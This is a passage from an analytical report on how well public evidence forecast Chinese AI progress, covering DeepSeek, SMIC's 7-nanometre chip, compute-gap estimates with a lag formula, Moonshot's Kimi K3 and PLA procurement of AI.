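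Regulators could also have made DeepSeek's work much harder. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed requiring developers to guarantee that all their training data and output were true and accurate, which Singer and Sheehan call "effectively impossible". Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July were milder. The government deserves some credit for giving way, but it was not following a long-term strategy for language models. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to a weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT.

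They also describe China's leaders as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success" after R1. They infer this surprise from what the leaders did next, and have no record of what the leaders had expected. Officials invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening the company's investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly handed over their passports. If the government had seen DeepSeek as a strategic asset all along, it would probably have taken such precautions earlier.

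The leadership seems to have made the opposite mistake only a few years earlier. Singer and Sheehan write that between 2020 and 2022 many in the party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in key areas of AI, and perhaps overtaken it. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. If officials with access to the companies, the register and the regulators' files were wrong twice, foreign analysts could not have worked out where China stood by reading those officials' plans.

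I̶n the end both sides have a point, and 

neither helps much with forecasting. Good universities and a protected market were useful to DeepSeek, but they were just as useful to Zhipu AI, Baidu and dozens of others. They help explain why some Chinese company succeeded, and say little about which one or when.

The state may have more influence over DeepSeek's successors. Venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to the first quarter of 2025, and state-owned enterprises and local governments led new AI projects. Companies that depend on official customers and investors have more reason to follow official priorities, so future plans could be a better guide to their work than the 2017 plan was to DeepSeek's.

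### SMIC's 7-nanometre chip

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process by a length in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area, which generally makes the chip faster or lets it use less power, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip. The 2015 roadmap called for mass production at 16 or 14 nanometres by 2020. SMIC began producing 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, and its managers were soon discussing the next generation.

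The difficulty was lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and China could not buy them. SMIC had older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, at 193 nanometres. A chipmaker can still print very fine patterns with these by splitting each pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so costs rise and more chips come out faulty. This method was publicly known, and the 2015 roadmap lists double and multiple exposure among the techniques to develop.

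In February 2020 SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, told investors that a process called N+1 was similar to 7-nanometre technology in power consumption and stability but slower, and that it did not need extreme ultraviolet machines. That December, Chinese media published a resignation letter in which Liang wrote that SMIC had finished developing its 7-nanometre technology and could begin trial production the following April.

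Physical evidence came in July 2022, when TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. A mining chip is a fairly easy first product because it repeats one small circuit many times and needs little memory. The discovery showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometre circuits, but not that it could make a complicated processor or mass-produce one.

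Huawei put the Mate 60 Pro on sale on 29 August 2023 without revealing who had made its main processor. Within days, TechInsights opened one and identified the processor, the Kirin 9000S, as a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC. Blaugher and colleagues confirm that SMIC made it with deep ultraviolet machines, using older equipment that export controls did not cover. They write that the speed and relative success of the effort surprised many industry experts.

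Public sources gave better warning of this chip than of either AI model. The firm, the approximate level and the method were public three and a half years before the phone's release, and a working chip was public 13 months before. Liang's letter gave a rough date for trial production. Outsiders did not know that Huawei would be the customer or how many chips SMIC could make. Blaugher and colleagues think that even after the Mate 60 Pro, the yield (the proportion of chips that work) was too low to supply the whole Chinese market.

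The national plans gave warning only of the general direction. Liang's statements were more specific because they described a process that SMIC was developing. But as a manager addressing investors, he had an interest in making progress sound good, so a cautious analyst had reason to wait for the TechInsights report. After July 2022, analysts had much less reason to be surprised that SMIC could work at 7 nanometres, but they could still reasonably be surprised that Huawei could sell a phone with such a processor a year later.

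In 2020 China's chip industry was far below its target for market share, but its leading factory was finishing work on a process more advanced than the roadmap's target for that year. Anyone who judged the industry by its self-sufficiency figures, which were much better known, would have been badly prepared for its technical progress.

### The lithography prototype

The same roadmap listed extreme ultraviolet lithography machines among the equipment that China wanted. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell any to China. China's goal of building its own was public from 2015, but the most important work towards it was not.

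In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype chipmaking machine early that year. People who knew about the project said the machine could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. They said the government wanted working chips by 2028, but that 2030 was more realistic. Some of the engineers reportedly worked under false names.

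Mischer had written in August 2025 that China "still cannot master" this kind of lithography. This was correct, and remained so after the Reuters report, because the prototype had never produced a chip and was a long way from being reliable enough for a factory. But a reader in August would probably not have guessed that a prototype had existed for months.

The evidence for the prototype is much weaker than the evidence for SMIC's chip. It comes from unnamed people, and no outsider has examined the machine, which is in a guarded laboratory. TechInsights could get SMIC's chip by buying a Mate 60 Pro in a shop. Manufacturing tools can therefore stay secret for years, but outsiders can examine a chip as soon as a consumer product containing it goes on sale.

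### Domestic AI chips in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 Chinese companies were selling many more AI chips at home, but the available figures are mostly market shares. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that Eric Xu of Huawei claimed the company's Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in Chinese sales, and that Huawei admitted Nvidia's share is hard to determine. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon were likely to dominate the market for AI servers. Some analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

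A high market share does not necessarily mean a large supply. Suppose Chinese customers buy 100 chips, 60 from Nvidia and 40 from domestic makers. If Nvidia leaves the market and domestic output rises to 45, the domestic share goes from 40 to 100 per cent while the total falls by more than half. Export controls have pushed Nvidia out of much of the market, so part of the rise in Huawei's share reflects the loss of a competitor. To know how much computing power China is gaining, an analyst would need the number of chips, the performance of each and the yield, the figures chipmakers are least willing to publish.

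The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei still trailed Nvidia's best products in performance and that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would go on sale in 2027. Huawei tries to compensate by linking many chips into large clusters. This can bring a whole system's performance closer to Nvidia's, but it usually uses more electricity and requires more chips, which makes low yields a bigger problem.

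Chinese chips are also better at running models than at training them. A company can run a model as many separate copies, so if one fails the others carry on. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a single fault can interrupt the whole job. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at running models but were struggling with training. By then, Huawei's chips had been used to refine an existing DeepSeek model, which is an advance on only running models but normally takes much less computing than training a large model from the beginning.

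Roberts wrote in the RUSI commentary that restrictions on reporting chip advances were making Chinese progress increasingly hard to understand. He gave no examples, so the extent of the restrictions is unclear. If they stop executives from describing new processes as freely as Liang did in 2020, analysts will lose the kind of warning that came earliest before the Mate 60 Pro. They can still take chips apart, but only once the chips are on sale.

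## Computing power as a predictor of model quality

The shortage of chips is also behind the most common forecast about Chinese AI, which is that Chinese models must stay behind because better models need more compute and Chinese laboratories have far less of it than American ones. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued after K3's release that export controls and the boom in data-centre investment both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability.

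Computing power has predicted which country leads in AI better than publication counts have. The country with more computing power has led every year since ChatGPT's release. Computing power has been much worse at predicting the size of the lead.

### The gap in chips and spending

Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, which means dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. On this measure, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Five American companies owned over 70 per cent, and Google alone had about a quarter. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

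A later estimate, based on customs records, gives a smaller gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about seven to one.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is.

| Source of chips | Estimate in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
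|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 per cent of Epoch AI's world estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents. Without the rented chips it would be 9 per cent, close to the customs-based figure. A second ChinaTalk writer independently estimated how much compute it would take to train and run China's models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

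This agreement makes the total more credible, but parts of it are uncertain. ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after news of a single alleged smuggling scheme. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

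Peak speed can also be misleading. By ChinaTalk's conversion, one Ascend 910C, Huawei's flagship chip at the time, counts as about five H20s, the weakened chips Nvidia designed for China. Yet the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 for training, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are therefore probably less useful for training than 2.8 million H100s would be.

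The gap in spending is at least as large. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to The Next Web (2026). That comparison leaves out government money, which matters more in China.

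Chinese executives have described an even larger gap. At a Beijing summit in January 2026, speakers including Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, spoke of American infrastructure ten to 100 times larger than China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The upper end is far above any of the chip counts. Executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, though they know better than outsiders how many of China's chips are usable.

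### From a compute gap to a lag in months

A simple formula turns such a ratio into a lag:

lag in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

Here k is the leader's advantage in effective compute, and g is the factor by which the frontier's effective compute grows each year. Effective compute is compute adjusted for how well a developer uses it, so a method that gives the same quality with half the compute doubles the developer's effective compute. The formula gives the number of years effective compute takes to grow by a factor of k at rate g.

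If the leader has ten times as much effective compute as the trailing developer (k = 10) and effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year (g = 10), the lag is ln(10)/ln(10), or one year. If the trailing developer then finds a 2.5-fold efficiency gain, the leader's advantage falls to 10/2.5 = 4, and the lag falls to ln(4)/ln(10) = 0.60 years, or about seven months. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured k or g for the leading laboratories with much precision.

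But Moonshot AI claimed the factor of 2.5 for K3 over its own K2, not over American models. If American developers also became 2.5 times as efficient in the year between K2 and K3, k would still be ten and the lag would still be a year. Their gains are harder to see because they publish less, but it would be strange if they had made none. They can also read Moonshot's papers and use its methods.

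Several published growth rates could serve as g. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A 2024 DeepSeek paper cites tenfold yearly growth in AI's demand for compute.

The first three figures cover only hardware, but g should also include better methods. If OpenAI's hardware grew fourfold a year and its methods improved 2.5-fold, g would be ten. The 2.5-fold gain is Moonshot's, applied here to an American company, so the calculation shows only that ten is plausible.

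The chip counts give values of 7 and 14 for k, and the executives' range gives 10 to 100. Mok also reports a much lower figure, the fourfold disadvantage in compute that DeepSeek acknowledged. The table gives the lag in months for each combination.

| Leader's advantage (k) | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (DeepSeek's figure) | 18 | 12 | 7 |
| 7 (where chips ended up) | 25 | 17 | 10 |
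| 10 (low end of executives' range) | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| 14 (who owns the chips) | 35 | 23 | 14 |
| 100 (high end of executives' range) | 60 | 40 | 24 |

Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months. Of the 15 combinations, only the one with the smallest advantage and the fastest growth matches it. An analyst who chose those two values in September 2024 would have expected a Chinese equivalent of o1-preview in April 2025, the same date that the average lag gives without chip data. An analyst who used the chip counts and OpenAI's growth rate would have expected it in 2026.

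Errors in the chip count also change the predicted lag. ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents shifts it by five months if g is ten, and by more than eight months if g is four. That uncertainty is roughly as large as the lag analysts are trying to predict.

The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of a change. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American models. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the sale would roughly double China's compute. Under the formula, doubling compute would shorten the lag by about four months if g is ten and six months if g is four, provided the leading laboratories received the same share of the new chips as they have of existing ones.

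### Has the lag followed the compute gap?

Epoch AI estimates that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by ownership, has fallen over time. If compute determines how far Chinese models lag, the lag should have grown.

The Chinese lag behind the American frontier may have grown slightly. In Epoch AI's scores, Chinese developers took an average of 4.7 months to match the five record-setting American models released between February and September 2024, and 6.1 months to match the nine released between December 2024 and February 2026. The frontier was rising faster by then, so the gap in capability grew proportionally more than the lag in time. This fits the compute argument, although the 1.4-month increase is small compared with the variation from one model to the next.

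In August 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres, found the opposite trend. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) compared open and closed models in three periods and concluded that the time open models took to catch up had halved in each. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the current period of AI agents. If g is constant, halving the lag requires k to fall to its square root, for instance from ten to about three, and the chip counts do not suggest such a fall.

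The trend depends on which models are compared. The open model that caught up in the first period was Meta's, so the series does not measure Chinese progress alone. In the current period, open models took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 but six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. There is too little evidence to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking, but it has clearly not grown as fast as the difference in spending.

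### DeepSeek's hardware before R1

An outsider could have learned a lot about DeepSeek's chips before R1's release. Mok writes that Liang began accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021, before the export controls, and that DeepSeek bought 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100.

In August 2024, five months before R1, DeepSeek described its A100 cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). The cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, dates from 2021 and has about 1,250 machines with eight A100s each. DeepSeek used a version of the chip that plugs into ordinary servers, and reported 83 per cent of the speed of Nvidia's standard system for about half the price. Around a third of the saving came from a simpler network, with 122 switches instead of 1,320.

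The cheaper design had slower connections between chips, which is a problem in training because the chips must repeatedly add their results together. DeepSeek wrote software called HFReduce that does the adding on each machine's ordinary processors while the AI chips continue with the next calculation.

ChinaTalk equates 10,000 A100s with about 3,150 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have about the same arithmetic speed as H100s but slower connections. The cluster in the August paper therefore had about 1.5 times the rated computing power of V3's cluster. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. The older cluster would have been less efficient than its rating suggests, but a reader of the paper had no good reason to think that DeepSeek lacked the compute for a large model. The paper also proposed a successor cluster designed for training mixture-of-experts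 models.

This was much better evidence of DeepSeek's capabilities than of what it would go on to do. An and colleagues mention that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had also built a cluster of over 10,000 chips, and that Alibaba had designed a network for training on H800s. Someone looking for Chinese companies with enough compute to build R1 would have found several.

After R1 was released, much larger figures circulated. Mok reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 H800s. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of these chips before the United States banned them in October 2023, so DeepSeek would have had 43 per cent of the country's supply. That share is hard to believe for a start-up competing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The 50,000 may include several kinds of Nvidia chip, as an estimate given to Wired did.

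### "Too compute poor"

SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as quoted by The Decoder. About a week later, Moonshot, which then had about 300 employees, seemed to disprove this by releasing K3.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, responded that "an extremely talented small team" and strong research on reinforcement learning, model design and data had made up for much of Moonshot's shortage of computing power. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China, which makes part of the export restrictions pointless.

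Read literally, the original statement may have been correct, since K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, Cloutier, Patel and colleagues wrote that K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but that they still preferred Fable for their daily work. Whether K3 "truly" reached the frontier depends on which of these comparisons one uses.

The statement was of little use as a forecast, though. It set no date and no measurable level, so a reader could not have told whether to expect a model three months or two years behind. Patel's explanation has a similar weakness. SemiAnalysis knew beforehand that Chinese companies could hire talented researchers and rent chips abroad, but evidently gave these facts too little weight when it made the statement.

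### How laboratories with fewer chips kept up

Chan says the small lag is probably due to a combination of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power abroad, distillation and other factors. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed, but there is some evidence on most of them.

The evidence for efficiency is the strongest, because outsiders can read the papers and inspect the models. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," according to Fortune (2026). Besides mixture of experts and attention methods that need less computation, Chan points to quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Moonshot built K2 Thinking to use four-bit numbers, and K3's weights are also four-bit. American companies use these techniques too, but Chan argues that Chinese companies put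 more of their research into them because they have to.

Rented chips are potentially the largest factor and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about one million H100-equivalents abroad, more than a third of its total for the country. The largest uncertainty is about a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle. Epoch AI notes that renting chips outside China is generally legal under current US rules, with some restrictions on users and uses.

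Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle to large training runs on these chips than the delay in sending data over long distances. ChinaTalk cites that delay as a reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use the chips this way, but during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre, so their distance from Beijing matters little.

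The export controls took so long to have an effect because Chinese customers had stockpiled chips. They bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022, then bought H800s and similar A800s in the year before the United States banned those too. InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot still used H800s to train K2, which came out 21 months after the ban on those chips. The advantage from stockpiling shrinks every year as the old chips wear out and newer models need more computing power.

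According to its launch post for K3, Moonshot ran some of its benchmarks on H20s, in one case instead of the H100s that the official test specifies. This is a small clue that Moonshot could get H20s more easily than H100s, but it doesn't suggest that the company trained K3 on them.

A country's total compute is a poor guide to how much goes into its best model. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so the American total greatly exceeds what OpenAI or Anthropic can use. In China, the cluster used to train DeepSeek-V3 contained under 2 per cent of the H800s sold in the country. According to The Decoder, executives at the Beijing summit said that a shortage of compute forces Chinese companies to concentrate on current projects. A company that does this can keep up for a while, but it has less compute left for the experiments that lead to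 new methods.

Laboratories that follow the leader may also need fewer such experiments. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one frontier laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how it did so. The others already know that the method works and can skip many of the first laboratory's failures. A gap in compute would then matter more for getting ahead than for staying close behind, which is roughly the pattern since 2023.

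These explanations also show why analysts could not use compute to identify the company behind the next surprise. Alibaba and ByteDance had far more money and chips than Moonshot or DeepSeek. Analysts needed to know how much compute each company devoted to its next model, and companies seldom publish that. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reported that the transcript of a conversation Liang had meant to keep private leaked in July 2026. In it, he answered investors' questions for about four hours, including some about DeepSeek's computing infrastructure.

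### Where the shortage shows

Defenders of the compute argument reply that the shortage is real but has effects that benchmark scores don't measure. A developer trains a model once but must run it for every user, so a popular model can need more chips after its release than before. Somaia made this distinction after K3, saying that a small laboratory may be able to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one".

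The clearest example is Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions three days after it announced K3. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reported that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded Moonshot's projections and brought its clusters close to their limit. Moonshot reserved all its available computing power for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, according to PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*.

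The pause is good evidence that Moonshot had little spare capacity for running K3. It is weaker evidence of a national shortage, because any company can underestimate demand for a new product. It also provides little evidence about training, the subject of the lag formula.

K3's price is also consistent with a shortage. R1 had cost a small fraction of what OpenAI charged, but Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that K3 "was not priced as a discount substitute". In tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, found K3 "very token hungry", meaning that it writes a lot of text to reach an answer. Ball works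 for a competitor, but if he is right, running the model uses up some of the compute that Moonshot saved in training. Moonshot may also simply have charged what customers were willing to pay for a better model.

K3 is also expensive to host. At four bits per parameter, its weights are about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on systems of 64 or more AI chips. Releasing the weights eased Moonshot's shortage, because companies with more chips could then serve the model to their customers. As Krywko put it, openness can turn other companies' computing power into an advantage. The pause therefore limited Moonshot's sales more than the spread of K3.

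The company's next model will test the argument about training more directly. Moonshot is discussing a Kimi K4 significantly larger than K3, but would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model*. A long delay or a smaller K4 would suggest that efficiency can make up for missing chips only for a limited time. If K4 appears on schedule, outsiders will need to know where it was trained to tell whether Moonshot managed without the additional chips or gained access to them abroad.

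## Military tenders, contracts and research papers

The Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also buys AI and advertises many of its purchases online. Its officers and suppliers also publish articles about the technology. Outsiders can learn from these documents what the military wants, sometimes years before the equipment appears in public, but seldom how well the equipment works or how much of it is in use.

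### Military-civil fusion

State-owned conglomerates have long made most of China's weapons. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged them to make civilian goods as well. The policy of military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping has expanded, instead mainly draws civilian companies and universities into military work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou write in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) that Beijing wants to give the military access to civilian technology and to make the conglomerates compete. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals have stayed the same.

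A military unit that wants bids from companies it has never dealt with has to explain publicly what it needs. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) think this is probably why many requests are so specific, even on sensitive subjects such as tracking satellites and making deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people).

### How notices become data

For a single purchase, a unit may publish a notice that it intends to buy something, then a request for proposals, and finally an award notice naming the winner. Researchers collect these documents in bulk, pick out the ones about AI, and label each by use or supplier. Most published work of this kind comes from CSET, the Georgetown research centre.

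CSET's first large study was *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy. They began with 66,207 records that the PLA and state defence companies had published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public notices of equipment contracts. They searched the notices for 14 keywords, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", which left 523 contracts. They then removed 180 by hand, because the keyword "learning" had also matched contracts for military education, and "automatic" had matched drilling equipment. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 per cent of the public equipment contracts.

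Fedasiuk and colleagues sorted these contracts into seven uses and checked their labels with Elicit, an AI research assistant. Elicit's output matched their labels in only half of the cases. Agreement rose to 62 per cent after one author reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels, so the totals for each use are approximate.

For the later studies, CSET had a much longer list of keywords and used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check whether each document concerned AI. When the two results differed, a person decided. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) instead read Chinese journal articles to find out what military specialists thought was going wrong.

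| Study | Documents | Period | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | Award notices | April–November 2020 | 343 contracts, 273 known suppliers |
| Bresnick | Journal articles | 2020–2022 | 130 articles, 59 of them on obstacles |
| McFaul and colleagues | Award notices | 2023–2024 | 2,857 notices, 1,560 winners |
| Probasco and colleagues | Requests for proposals | 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 requests |

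The later set of award notices uses a broader definition of AI than the earlier one. It covers hardware that "may" support AI, and the keywords that counted in a project's title include "data", "server" and "simulation". The increase from an average of 43 notices a month in 2020 to 119 in 2023–2024 therefore does not show that purchases nearly tripled. A comparison within the later study is safer. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 per cent (they give it as 16).

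### What the military wanted

The 2020 contracts break down as follows.

| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
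| Other | 41 | 12% |

Most of the vehicles were drones, and the notices rarely made clear whether a drone could fly itself or needed a remote pilot. The contracts were small, averaging $240,000 among those that listed a price. One of the larger ones was a $900,000 army order for "drone swarm targets".

Probasco and colleagues found a much wider range of requests in 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for a deepfake system that would collect source material in at least ten languages. Many requests were for ways to find ships and submarines, such as using AI to recognise underwater sounds. Probasco and colleagues connect these naval requests with the PLA's wish to counter the US Navy, whose submarines are harder to detect than China's.

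They did not count the requests by use, because many involved several uses or gave too little detail. Their account of the PLA's priorities is therefore a judgement based on reading a large number of the documents, and nobody can check it against totals. They found no requests for major weapons. Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the units were trying out prototypes and expected some to fail.

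### Who supplied it

Private companies made up 166 of the 273 known suppliers in 2020, or 61 per cent. About two thirds of these companies had started since 2010, and most had fewer than 50 employees.

McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts in 2023 and 2024. They classed 243 as "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. But the state-owned companies received more money, $243 million against $101 million, because their average contract was over four times as large. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and the electronics conglomerate CETC won 90.

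The label "nontraditional vendor" probably makes the private sector look more independent than it is, because it is based on what companies report about themselves. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners included iFlytek executives. iFlytek itself has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

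The supplier lists were a good guide to which companies worked for the military, but they were little help in predicting who would build the next leading language model. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in Zhejiang province. Only five of the 331 suppliers whose headquarters McFaul and colleagues could locate were in Zhejiang, while over a quarter were in Beijing. Military contracts would therefore have given someone searching for promising AI companies little reason to look in Hangzhou.

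### The $1.6 billion estimate

The best-known number from this research in 2021 was an estimate of the PLA's AI spending, which appeared to be about the same as the US military's, according to The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat*.

Fedasiuk and colleagues had found contracts worth $49 million. They arrived at a much larger figure by taking the PLA's equipment budget, about $86 billion, and assuming that AI's share of the money was the same as its share of the public contracts:

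0.019 × $86 billion ≈ $1.6 billion a year

If the contracts without a listed price had the same average value as the rest, all 343 would be worth about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year, a thirteenth of the larger estimate.

Some of the difference must be real, because the sample is incomplete and leaves out secret projects. But the calculation assigns a $240,000 software contract the same share of the budget as an average equipment contract, although ships and aircraft cost far more. The $1.6 billion estimate is meant as a floor, but the true figure could be lower if AI contracts are smaller than average.

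Fedasiuk and colleagues put Chinese military spending on AI at $1.6–2.7 billion. They cite estimates that the US military spent $0.8–1.3 billion on AI in 2020, and another $1.7–3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Because their Chinese count includes drones, the closer comparison is with the American total of $2.5–4.8 billion, which barely overlaps with the Chinese range.

### Llama and DeepSeek in military hands

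Military researchers can download an open-weight model and adapt it, which is cheaper than starting from scratch. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper from that June about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions based on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The team, which included researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They hoped it would help to gather intelligence and support decisions.

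ChatBIT was an experiment, and the researchers did not state whether any unit was using it. Its 100,000 records are a tiny amount of text for a language model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had little means of enforcing them once anyone could download the weights. The paper showed that PLA researchers were interested in language models and able to adapt one. It did not indicate how good China's own models were about to become, because ChatBIT was built on an American model.

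The requests for DeepSeek's models are more relevant to R1. Probasco and colleagues mention such requests among the documents they collected, which run to 31 December 2024. Some military buyers had therefore asked for DeepSeek by name at least 20 days before R1 came out, when a list of China's leading AI start-ups could still leave the company out.

This might have been a useful clue to the firm, but CSET published it only in February 2026. CSET also does not report how many requests named DeepSeek, which of its models the units wanted, or how many requests named other developers. If units asked for Alibaba's and Zhipu AI's models just as often, the requests would not have singled out DeepSeek. CSET's published search keywords include PanGu, Huawei's family of models, but not DeepSeek, so the search could find a request for DeepSeek only through another term, such as "large model".

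A request for a DeepSeek model also does not mean that DeepSeek works for the military. Many of the requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which would have excluded DeepSeek, founded in 2023. An older contractor could still download DeepSeek's model and install it for the buyer.

Military interest became easier to see after DeepSeek released R1. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle in February 2025 that ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. The tenders are evidence of demand, and the vehicle is evidence that Norinco had built something to show, but neither indicates how well DeepSeek's model performs in military use. The timing suggests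 that military buyers were mostly responding to DeepSeek's success, so these tenders would not have helped anyone predict it.

### From a stated aim to a system in use

In one case, the public aim of military-civil fusion led to equipment that outsiders have seen in operation. Chinese leaders wanted private companies to do more military work, and from 2013 introduced major reforms to make this easier. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden in 2016. The company later sold a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state-owned sector supplied the PLA with a complete military system.

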